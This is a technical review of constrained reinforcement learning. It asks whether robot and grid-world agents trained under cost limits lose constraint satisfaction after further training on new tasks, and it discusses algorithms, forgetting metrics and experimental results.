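# Do constrained reinforcement learning agents lose constraint satisfaction when trained on new tasks? The experimental evidence

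## Constrained agents, task sequences and forgetting

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions in an environment) improves by trial and error. The environment returns a number after each action, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. Some of the actions an agent tries do harm. For example, a robot arm may damage itself or the industrial plant around it while it is still learning. Safe (or constrained) reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks unsafe behaviour such as a collision or speeding. A constrained agent learns to earn reward while keeping its cost under a limit.

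Most constrained reinforcement learning methods assume that the environment stays the same. A machine in long use meets new goals, new layouts and broken parts, and further training changes the same neural network that produced its earlier behaviour. Networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, and this forgetting may or may not extend to safety. Constraint forgetting is a rise in cost or violations on an earlier task caused by later training, and reward forgetting is the corresponding fall in reward or success. Researchers have studied reward forgetting for decades, but few studies have tested constraint forgetting directly. One used grid worlds, and two by a group at Vanderbilt University used simulated robots.

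### The constrained decision process

For example, a robot on an open floor might have to reach a goal without touching the hazards scattered around it. At each step it receives a state *s*, made up of coarse distance readings and the positions of its joints. Its policy, π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action *a* in that state. A neural network with weights θ computes these probabilities, and training changes the weights. The robot receives a small reward for moving towards the goal and a large one for reaching it, and it incurs a cost whenever it touches a hazard. Touching a hazard doesn't necessarily slow the robot down, so the fastest route often runs straight over the hazards.

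The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out as follows. The return *J*(π) is the reward that the policy π can expect to collect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The expected cost, $J_C(\pi)$, has the same form with cost in place of reward. With a cost limit *d*, the problem is

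$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, where an episode is one run from a starting position to a time limit. With *d* = 25, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half still satisfies the constraint.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward and do without a separate limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and because a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not guarantee safety during training. Achiam and colleagues had already shown that the range of workable penalties can be narrow. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised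 it for leaving a smaller safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1 it accumulated massive penalties, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

Ray and colleagues also conjectured that separate constraints would transfer between tasks more easily than rewards do. For example, a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible for the cost function, which is the rule by which the environment assigns cost. But even if the cost function transfers, a policy that has learned to satisfy a constraint on one task might not still satisfy it after training on another.

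Their paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that report reward and cost separately. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it into the suite that much later work uses. Its robots for single-agent tasks include a simple point-like machine, a car, a racing car, a four-legged "doggo" and an ant. They navigate to goals, push boxes, press buttons or run in circles, and incur costs for entering hazard areas, touching pillars, displacing fragile vases or crossing a boundary. In other tasks, walking robots earn more reward the faster they move but must respect a speed limit. The suite supplies individual tasks, and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) built sequences from variants of two of the speed-limit tasks by removing and restoring the robots' legs.

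### How the algorithms treat cost

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes no account of cost at all. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to improve a policy in small, stable steps. The agent collects a batch of experience, and the algorithm then maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

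Here $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action taken at step *t* divided by the old one, and the advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better that action was than the policy's average in the same state. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before doesn't increase the objective any further. PPO computes the advantages from reward alone, so a collision affects its updates only if it also reduces the robot's reward.

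Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, builds the limit into every update. From a batch of experience with the present policy $\pi_k$, it estimates the present cost and predicts how a slightly different policy would change it. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

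The first keeps predicted cost under the limit, where $A_C$ is the advantage computed from cost. The second caps the size of the step, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Predictions err, so Achiam and colleagues also proved a worst case: after one update the expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

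where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a loose guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. In practice CPO relies on a search that shortens any step whose estimated cost is too high, and when no nearby policy meets the limit it takes a step that only reduces cost. It works out the weight on cost from scratch at each update.

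PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of PPO, subtracts cost times an adjustable weight λ and maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$. After each batch it changes the weight by the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+K_I\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

so λ climbs while cost is over the limit and falls while cost is under it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed why this tends to overshoot. The weight is a running sum of past violations. It stays low until violations have piled up, and it stays high for a while after they have stopped. In most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, cost either swung back and forth across the limit or overshot it and settled slowly.

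Their remedy, CPPO-PID, borrows a feedback controller from engineering:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Δ is the present excess of cost over the limit, *I* is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, which counts as zero when cost is falling. The proportional term reacts at once, and the derivative term reacts before cost reaches the limit. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, the rule reduces to the one in PPO-Lag. In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, the proportional term damped the swings, and the derivative term removed the overshoot in a hard button-pressing task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes both of these update rules as special cases.

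Comparisons of these methods have given mixed results. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept to the constraint limit better than a Lagrangian baseline. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, later found that CPO did poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods.

For a sequence of tasks, the source of the $J_C$ estimate matters more. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID all estimate $J_C$ from episodes the agent has just run in its current environment. After a task switch (a change to a new reward, new dynamics or a new layout), the estimate covers only the new task, so the algorithm enforces the limit only on that task. The agent could then far exceed the limit on the old task without any change in the quantities used to train it.

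### The right weight on cost changes with the task

Unless it is reset, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID carry the penalty weight λ, or the accumulated excess used to compute it, from one task to the next. This single number affects the strength of the penalty but contains no information about where the hazards were or how the robot avoided them. It may also be wrong for the next task.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the best weight λ varies. They trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with a point robot that navigates among hazards and four with walking or hopping robots under a speed limit. For each task they tested 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per value. The weight that brought cost down to a given limit depended heavily on the task,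 and also on the limit. The best weight varied even though the researchers had corrected for scale by balancing the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. Without such a correction, differences in units would explain some of the variation, since multiplying every reward by ten makes the correct λ ten times larger, as Stooke and colleagues point out.

Automatic adjustment did not always keep the average cost within the limit of 10. On the goal task, PPO-Lag ended at an average cost of 9.06 and CPPO-PID at 27.47. On the circle task, both stayed within the limit, at 9.61 and 4.10 respectively. Neither method had the lower cost on both tasks, though the comparison used only one setting of CPPO-PID's controller, with its derivative term switched off.

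These agents each trained on one task from scratch, so the study did not directly test task switches. Its results do suggest a likely problem, though. A weight λ that has settled on the old task will often be too low for the new one, and cost will then exceed the limit until λ rises enough. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar lag within a single task. Their Lagrangian baseline kept the circling ant close to its limit until around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the weight it needed rose faster than the update rule could raise λ. An agent could therefore show a burst of violations just after a task switch, an onset spike, without having forgotten anything.

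### Catastrophic forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

Catastrophic forgetting is a network's abrupt loss of what it learned on task A when it trains on task B. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to training on B changing weights that were important for A. Mixing examples of both tasks during training avoids the problem, because the network can fit both at once. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, with returns to earlier games, and scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Under ordinary training, the total score stayed below 1 out of a possible 10.

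Their countermeasure is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\mu}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^{*}_{A,i})^2 .$$

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its value in $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of task A. The coefficient μ sets how much the old task counts overall. $F_i$, the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for weight *i*, sets the stiffness of that weight's spring. It is large when a small change in the weight would greatly alter the network's outputs on task A. The springs need unequal stiffness. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every weight the same spring in an image-classification test, the network kept more of task A but could not learn task B properly. With EWC it learned B and kept A, and the Atari agents learned to play several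 games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the effect on image classification, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

The EWC penalty includes neither reward nor cost. For an agent, $F_i$ measures how strongly a weight affects the probabilities of its actions, so EWC preserves the agent's old behaviour, whether it steered round hazards or drove over them. Coursey and colleagues estimate $F_i$ using a sample from the last episode on the old task, and a careful agent may come near few hazards in one episode. Weights that matter only in those rare moments could then get little protection. Nobody in this literature appears to have tested this.

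### Why old costs may rise, and why they may not

A short calculation shows what later training does to an earlier constraint. Suppose that an agent has finished task A and now trains on task B with a Lagrangian method. Each update moves the weights by a small step η in the direction $\nabla J^{B}-\lambda\nabla J_C^{B}$, towards more reward and less cost on B. To a first approximation, the expected cost on A changes by

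$$\Delta J_C^{A}\approx\eta\,\nabla J_C^{A}\cdot\big(\nabla J^{B}-\lambda\nabla J_C^{B}\big).$$

If the product is positive, the cost on A rises, and the update contains no term from A to correct the increase.

Constraint satisfaction is most at risk when the new task lacks the old hazards. Cost on B is then zero, and the weight rule lowers λ by $K_I d$ at every update. With $K_I$ = 0.01 and *d* = 25, a weight of 1 falls to zero in four updates. The limit doesn't affect CPO's step either, because no nearby policy can break it. Both kinds of constrained agent then train exactly as unconstrained ones would. The detours that kept the robot safe on A only delay its arrival at the goal on B, so training favors removing them.

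The same expression shows when the cost on A need not rise. If the hazard recurs in B and the robot avoids it in a similar way, the two cost gradients point in similar directions, and the second term also holds down the cost on A as long as λ is above zero. If the quickest behaviour on B is also safe on A, the first term does not raise the cost on A. If the two tasks depend on different weights, the product is close to zero. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks have so many equivalent weight settings that one suited to B probably lies close to the one found for A, although ordinary training has no particular tendency to find it.

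Reward forgetting can reduce cost. A robot that has forgotten how to run cannot exceed a speed limit, and Coursey and colleagues note that a poor policy usually stays safe in their speed-limit tasks. A fall in reward on an old task therefore doesn't prove that the robot has also stopped satisfying the constraint, and a low cost may only mean that it has stopped doing anything useful.

### The formal problem

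Coursey and colleagues wrote down what an agent would have to achieve to avoid both kinds of forgetting. Let τ be the present task and κ any task on which the agent has already trained. $V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy π on task κ from state *s*, $V_\pi^{C,(\kappa)}(s)$ is the expected discounted cost, and $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy found when the agent trained on κ. For a single cost, their Definition 1 asks for the policy that maximises $V_\pi^{(\tau)}(s)$ subject to

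$$V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s)\ \ge\ V_{\pi^*_\kappa}^{(\kappa)}(s)-\epsilon\qquad\text{for every earlier task }\kappa,$$

$$V_\pi^{C,(\kappa)}(s)\ \le\ d^{(\kappa)}\qquad\text{for every earlier task }\kappa\text{ and for }\tau .$$

Reward on an earlier task may fall by up to a tolerance ε, but every earlier cost limit must still be met in full. These limits apply to average cost, and Coursey and colleagues call them soft constraints. They also assume that tasks change abruptly and that the timing of each change is available to the agent.

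An agent can show constraint forgetting without breaching Definition 1. For example, its cost on an old task may rise from 5 to 20 but stay under a limit of 25. An agent that finished the old task right at its limit, where CPO tends to settle, has no such margin, so any increase in cost would breach the definition. PPO ignores the cost condition, while CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID apply it to τ but not to any κ.

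More than a decade before, *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) had introduced a method that kept the constraints of earlier tasks in the problem. Each task *t* has its own policy parameters, $\alpha_t = L s_t$, where the matrix *L* holds knowledge shared by all tasks and the vector $s_t$ adapts it to task *t*. Safety is defined by linear inequalities, $A_t\alpha_t\le b_t$, which can represent limits on joint torque or position. In each round, the learner first solves for *L* and the vectors $s_t$ without the inequalities, then projects the result back into the region where the inequalities hold for all tasks observed so far. An update to the shared knowledge therefore cannot push an old task's parameters outside its safe region, as long as the inequalities describe safety correctly.

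That condition is demanding, and Achiam and colleagues objected that safety constraints need not be linear in a policy's parameters. They also objected that the method's inner optimisation takes too much computation for deep networks. Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method on simple dynamical systems and on the control of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their main theoretical result is that regret, the gap between the learner's accumulated loss and that of the best fixed solution in hindsight, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Regret counts the loss on whichever task comes up in each round, so it does not show how the final policy would do on a much earlier task. Coursey and colleagues note that the 2015 study did not measure forgetting.

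## How a loss of constraint satisfaction is measured

### Re-tests, revisits and transfer tests

After an agent has learned task A under a cost limit and then trained on task B, a re-test runs it on A again with learning switched off and records its cost. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) proposed a similar test of performance, which would track an agent's results on its first Atari game while it learned others. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, used a re-test to measure safety. They trained agents to avoid dangerous squares in small grid worlds, trained them further on a new layout, and then ran them again on the old one.

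A revisit also returns the agent to A, but the agent keeps learning. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) used this design, as did the larger study that Coursey and colleagues published in 2026. Their walking robots lose legs, get them back and lose them again during training. A revisit shows operators how much harm an agent does when old conditions return during service, but it measures forgetting less clearly. In the first few episodes the agent behaves much as it would in a re-test, but training soon starts to correct its violations. A low cost over the whole revisit could mean that the agent remembered the constraint or that it quickly relearned it.

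A transfer test measures cost only on B, to find out whether training on A made the agent safer there. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) pointed out that earlier work on transfer had not investigated the safety problems that can arise when a policy first runs in a new environment, before it has adapted. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defined two measures for this period. Safety jump-start is how much closer to the cost limit a pretrained agent begins than an agent that learns from scratch. With a limit of 25, if the pretrained agent starts at a cost of 35 and the other at 80, the jump-start is 45. If the pretrained agent starts below the limit, the jump-start is only the amount by which the other agent exceeds the limit, which here is 55. The second measure, the difference in time to safety, is how many fewer interactions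 the pretrained agent needs before its cost falls below the limit.

More recent work, such as *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), on autonomous lane changing, also focuses on safety while the agent adapts to its new task. An agent could do well on all these measures and yet no longer satisfy its constraint on A.

### Constraint forgetting and reward forgetting

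Let $\theta_A$ be the network's weights at the end of training on A, and $\theta_{AB}$ its weights after further training on B. Using average cost and reward per episode on task A, the two kinds of forgetting are

$$F_C=J_C^{A}(\theta_{AB})-J_C^{A}(\theta_A),\qquad F_R=J^{A}(\theta_A)-J^{A}(\theta_{AB}).$$

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021), a set of robot-arm tasks for studying continual learning, uses the same formula for success but reverses the order of subtraction, so that a positive number is a loss in both cases. It subtracts the success rate on a task at the end of the whole sequence from the rate at the end of that task's own training.

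An agent's cost can rise without exceeding the cost limit. An agent can also be over its limit with zero constraint forgetting if it already exceeded the limit when it finished training on A, as CPPO-PID did on the goal task of Spoor and colleagues.

If an agent's cost is just under the limit after training on the first task, a small increase is enough to breach it, so a count of breaches partly measures how close to the limit each algorithm settles on that task. An experiment needs to report the limit and the agent's cost on the first task before and after training on the new one.

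### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent trains on task A with a cost limit of 25 and ends with a cost of 20 and a reward of 2,000. An agent trained on A without a constraint has a cost of 500. The constrained agent then trains on task B. When it is tested on A again, its cost has risen to 60 and its reward has fallen to 1,200.

The agent has tripled its cost and now exceeds its limit by 35. It has also lost 40% of its reward. But constrained training had originally reduced cost by 480, from 500 to 20, and the agent has lost only a small part of that gain:

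$$\frac{60-20}{500-20}=\frac{40}{480}\approx 8\%.$$

The breach matters most if the limit marks a real danger. To judge whether safety is more fragile than skill, it is better to compare the proportional losses, and here the agent lost 8% of its safety and 40% of its reward. This comparison assumes that an untrained agent would earn a reward of about zero, so that all 2,000 came from training.

The 8% also depends heavily on the unconstrained agent's cost. If that cost were only 100, the same rise would be 40/80, or half of the safety gain. Such differences occur in practice. In the 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues, PPO accumulated about 22 times as much cost on an intact two-legged robot as on the same robot without its front leg.

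In a second invented case, training on B makes the agent forget how to move. When it returns to A, it stands still, touches nothing and earns no reward.

| Measure on task A | Agent still moves | Agent no longer moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before and after B | 20 → 60 | 20 → 0 |
| Over the limit of 25 afterwards? | Yes | No |
| Constraint forgetting | 40 | −20 |
| Share of safety gain lost | 8% | −4% |
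| Reward before and after B | 2,000 → 1,200 | 2,000 → 0 |
| Share of reward lost | 40% | 100% |

A cost figure needs to be read alongside the reward from the same episodes, because the agent that no longer moves appears safer when judged by cost alone. A low cost can also be misleading when an agent hasn't forgotten anything. Coursey and colleagues found that agents using experience replay, which mixes stored experience from earlier tasks into training, had a fairly low total cost on the two-legged robot, and they attribute this largely to slow learning.

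### Total cost

Both Coursey studies measure safety by total cost, which they calculate for each task as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i ,$$

where the $c_i$ are the costs recorded during all training on the task and *N* is the number of visits to it. This resembles the cost rate that Ray and colleagues recommend, which is the average cost over the whole of training. Both measure the harm an agent does while it learns. Ray and colleagues report the safety of the final policy separately.

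Total cost cannot isolate forgetting because it combines violations from first learning, from each return to a task and from relearning. Suppose two agents each visit a task four times (again with invented numbers). One has a cost of 800 on its first visit and none afterwards. The other has a cost of 50 on its first visit and 250 on each of the next three. Both have a total cost of 200 when averaged over the four visits, although the first agent never forgot the constraint and the second had a higher cost on every return than on its first visit. In the Coursey experiments, the number of visits also differs between tasks. The robots train four times with all their legs but only twice with each kind of damage, so first learning makes up a larger share of the visits to the damaged tasks.

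The published totals also look too small to be sums over every time step. Exceeding the speed limit adds a cost of 1 per step, and each visit lasts a million steps. In the 2025 study, agents trained with PPO and EWC ignored the limit and ran the intact two-legged robot as fast as they could, but their total cost was about 25,000. The totals are useful for comparing algorithms within a study, but converting them to cost per episode would be unreliable.

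### Forgetting scores based on reward

The Coursey studies also report forgetting scores, but these are computed from reward or task success, never from cost. A high score shows that an agent has become worse at running or moving objects, but not whether it has become less safe. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on self-improving robots, likewise warns that a robot can retain task performance without retaining safety. An equivalent score for cost would be easy to calculate by subtracting the average cost in the last episodes of one visit to a task from the average in the first episodes of the next visit. The 2026 study plots cost around some task switches but does not report this number.

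The 2025 study uses a task forget percentage:

$$100\times\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{final}_i-\text{immediate}_i}{|\text{final}_i|}.$$

"Final" is the reward at the end of the previous visit, and "immediate" is the reward in the first episode of the next one. The published averages range from −507% to 108%. Values over 100% are possible because reward can be negative. An agent that earned 1,000 and then −80 on its return has forgotten 108%. Large negative values arise when an agent had learned little by the end of its previous visit and then improved while training on other tasks. An agent that earned 500 and then 3,035 on its return scores −507%. The immediate reward is also noisy because it comes from a single episode.

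In 2026 Coursey and colleagues averaged reward over 20 episodes instead. This reduces noise, but the agent may already have relearned something by the twentieth episode. They also report normalised forgetting, which divides the average fall in reward by the difference between the agent's initial and final reward. This makes tasks with different reward scales comparable, but it is unreliable when the agent has learned almost nothing, because the divisor is then close to zero.

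Normalised forgetting can be misleading when an algorithm's performance barely varies, as the robot-arm experiment shows. CPPO-PID succeeded at about 1% of attempts, and its success rate hardly changed between visits, with raw forgetting between −0.01 and 0 on each task. Its normalised forgetting was still −0.618, the best score of any algorithm in that experiment. Dividing a change of 0.01 by a range of 0.016 would give a number of about that size. PPO's score of 0.440 looks much worse, but PPO succeeded at 89% of attempts and so had far more performance to lose. The share of safety gain lost, used in the worked example, similarly becomes meaningless on a task where an unconstrained agent is almost as safe as a constrained one.

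### Safety rates in grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues use the critical-state safety rate instead of a cost limit. This rate is the proportion of safety-critical states in which the agent's most probable action is safe. They call a state safety-critical if at least one available action is unsafe, meaning that it has any chance of taking the agent into a dangerous state at the next step. Every safety-critical state counts equally, including those the agent never reaches.

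Their other measure is the trajectory safety rate. They describe it as the expected proportion of episodes without an unsafe action, but their formula averages over the states the agent visits. If an agent visits ten states in an episode and acts unsafely in one, the episode scores 0 under the description and 0.9 under the formula. The published results appear to follow the description. In one grid world, agents retrained without protection had an average rate of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30 over ten training runs, as they would if one run scored 1 and the other nine scored 0.

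The same agents had a critical-state rate of 0.88. They still chose safely in most of the dangerous states, but one bad choice on the usual route is enough to make an episode unsafe. In another grid world the trajectory rate was higher, at 1.00 against a critical-state rate of 0.93, because the agents' route avoided the states where they would have chosen badly. The trajectory rate measures harm from the usual starting point, while the critical-state rate also detects forgetting that would cause harm only if the agent started elsewhere or strayed from its route. With the critical-state rate, researchers are also less likely to mistake an agent that never gets near a hazard for a careful one.

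Both rates depend only on which action is most probable. In an example from Anisimov and colleagues, a policy that assigns probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 to two safe actions and 0.40 to an unsafe one counts as safe. If the probabilities shift to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the policy counts as unsafe, although the unsafe action has become slightly less likely. Anisimov and colleagues assume that the agent always takes its most probable action, and this is the right way to score such an agent. An agent that samples its actions, as PPO does during training, would take the unsafe action about 40% of the time under either policy.

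### Average cost and severity

Average cost can also hide how severe the violations are. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel et al., 2024) criticizes it for treating rare, severe events as equal to frequent, mild ones, and proposes a metric based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For example, a robot that stays inside a hazard for twelve steps and a robot that brushes against hazards twelve separate times both have a cost of 12, but their longest unsafe runs are 12 and 1. If training on B changed a robot's behavior from the second pattern to the first, average cost would show no constraint forgetting, but EMCC would rise.

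EMCC counts unsafe steps and ignores the size of the cost at each one. This matters little when every violation has a cost of 1. But in the robot-arm tasks that Coursey and colleagues built, the cost is the tilt of a coffee mug in degrees, so a mug lying flat has a cost of 90 at every step. A long, slight tilt would therefore have a higher EMCC than a short but complete spill.

Another possible measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, which Ray and colleagues mention as a possible form of constraint. Calculating it over the worst 5% of episodes, for instance, would reveal an agent that usually keeps costs low but occasionally incurs a very high one. Researchers could calculate all of these measures from the costs at each step of the re-test episodes, so publishing those costs would be more useful than an average.

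### What a clean test needs

Three studies test constraint forgetting directly, but none uses all the controls needed to separate it from other effects. A study should at least re-test the agent with learning switched off. The tests before and after training on task B should use the same starting positions and the same method of choosing actions, either sampling or always taking the most probable one.

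Cost on A may change even without a task switch. With PPO-Lag, for example, it often swings across the limit, so if training on A stops at a low point, a later measurement will probably be higher whatever the agent did in between. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) also distinguishes forgetting between tasks from forgetting within a single task. To isolate the effect of the switch, researchers need to copy the agent at the end of A, train one copy on B and the other on A for the same number of steps, and re-test both on A. If cost rises from 20 to 60 in the copy trained on B and from 20 to 30 in the copy trained on A, only 30 of the 40 points are attributable to the switch. Anisimov and colleagues compare their retrained agents with the original agent, which had no further training, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the switch from changes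 that would have happened anyway.

A constrained agent's cost can be compared with that of an unconstrained agent. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents to check that doing the task well did not automatically produce safe behaviour. The Safety Gym documentation, reposted by Ecosyste.ms, recommends normalising scores with reference results from unconstrained PPO. For a test of forgetting, the unconstrained agent should also be trained on the same sequence of tasks. If its cost on task A falls sharply after training on task B, it has probably lost the ability to reach the hazards, and a constrained agent may have too.

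Training runs with different random seeds can produce very different agents. Wołczyk and colleagues typically used 20 seeds and calculated confidence intervals, whereas Anisimov and colleagues used ten and the Coursey studies used five. Ten seeds give an imprecise estimate when each run scores either 0 or 1. If six of ten agents stay safe, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. Small samples are also a serious problem when costs vary widely. In the robot-arm experiment, PPO's total cost averaged about 112,000 with a standard deviation of about 246,000, although that spread includes differences between tasks as well as between seeds. Calculating each agent's change in cost before averaging removes the differences between agents that existed before training on B.

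Finally, a re-test shows how an agent behaves now, but not whether training on B erased its knowledge of the hazards or only overrode it. Relearning speed can help distinguish these cases. Psychologists have long used faster relearning, known as savings, as a measure of memory, and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that it can detect memories that tests of recall miss. After the re-test, researchers would switch learning back on and count the episodes until cost on A fell below the limit. The difference in time to safety that Yang and colleagues defined for new tasks would also work here.

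The best comparison is with an agent that has trained on B but never on A, because training on B may teach skills that help on A. If the agent returning to A needs 20 episodes to satisfy the constraint and the comparison agent needs 300, much of the old knowledge probably survived, whereas it was probably erased if both need 300. With PPO-Lag or CPPO-PID, both agents must start with the same penalty weight and the same accumulated excess cost, since a higher penalty would reduce cost faster whatever the agent remembered. The count should also continue until reward has recovered, because an agent that has forgotten how to move would otherwise appear to relearn the constraint immediately.

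## Grid-world agents re-tested on the hazards of their first task

Anisimov and colleagues ran the most direct test of constraint forgetting so far by re-testing grid-world agents on the hazards of their first task. All ten agents retrained with ordinary PPO had previously crossed a sixteen-square frozen lake safely, but nine of them walked into a hole when re-tested.

### Two grid worlds

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses the ice to a goal by moving up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and falling into a hole ends the episode. Only the locations of the holes differ between Task 1 and Task 2. The network receives the agent's position and a task label, but not the locations of the holes. The agent therefore stores whatever it has learned about the holes in its weights, which link each position and label to a move.

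In Poisoned Apple, the agent moves on a grid of 25 squares and receives a reward of 1 for each safe apple and −1 for each poisoned one. Eating a poisoned apple is a violation but doesn't end the episode. Anisimov and colleagues consider this the harder setting because the network receives no task label. But the network does receive the contents of every square, including the poisoned apples, so a single rule (never step on a poisoned apple) would be enough for both layouts.

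The agents did not learn that rule. Before any training on Task 2, they completed it every time but earned an average reward of −0.04. On Task 1 they had earned 1.96, which looks like two safe apples minus a small deduction for time. On that reading, −0.04 would be one safe apple and one poisoned one, with the same deduction. Ray and colleagues had conjectured that constraints would transfer between tasks more easily than rewards. The constraint was the same in both layouts and the hazard was visible, but the safe behaviour did not carry over.

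Anisimov and colleagues then trained the agents on Task 2 in three ways: with PPO alone, with PPO plus an EWC penalty, and with their own method, SafeAdapt, which keeps the weights inside a region certified as safe for Task 1. Training lasted at most 50,000 steps in Frozen Lake and 20,000 in Poisoned Apple, but could end early once an agent solved Task 2.

### Results in the smallest layouts

The table gives averages on Task 1. Its two safety columns are the critical-state and trajectory safety rates.

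| World | Training on Task 2 | Safe choices in critical states | Fully safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | PPO | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| | PPO with EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Poisoned Apple | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| | PPO | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| | PPO with EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

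Each run had one test episode, so the Frozen Lake averages can be converted into counts. With plain PPO, nine of the ten agents fell into holes, and the average reward of zero shows that the other didn't reach the goal either. With EWC, four agents fell, three reached the goal and three did neither. With SafeAdapt, nine reached the goal and one avoided the holes but ran out of time. All thirty agents solved Task 2.

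After plain PPO, the published rate of safe choices was 0.88 in every run. One wrong choice among eight critical squares would give this rate (0.875 before rounding). That wrong choice is likely to be on the agent's usual route, because training on Task 2 mostly changes choices on squares along the new route, and both routes begin at the same square.

The task label should have allowed the network to keep the two routes separate. But the label was set to Task 2 throughout the second stage of training, so no update trained the network to keep behaving differently under the Task 1 label, and the label made it no more likely to retain both maps.

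In Poisoned Apple, the losses varied between runs. The agents chose safely in 93% of critical states on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so at least one must have chosen safely in about 82% or fewer. Reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, which suggests that the agents collected one safe apple instead of two. That may be why their route still missed the poisoned apples, since an agent that completes only half of its task has fewer opportunities to make a dangerous mistake. Part of this apparent safety may therefore be due to lost skill.

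### Safety loss and reward loss

In both worlds, reward fell further than either measure of safety. In Frozen Lake, agents retrained with plain PPO lost 12% of their safe choices, 90% of their safe episodes and all of their reward. Agents retrained with EWC lost 6%, 40% and 70%. In Poisoned Apple, agents retrained with plain PPO lost 7% of their safe choices, none of their safe episodes and 54% of their reward.

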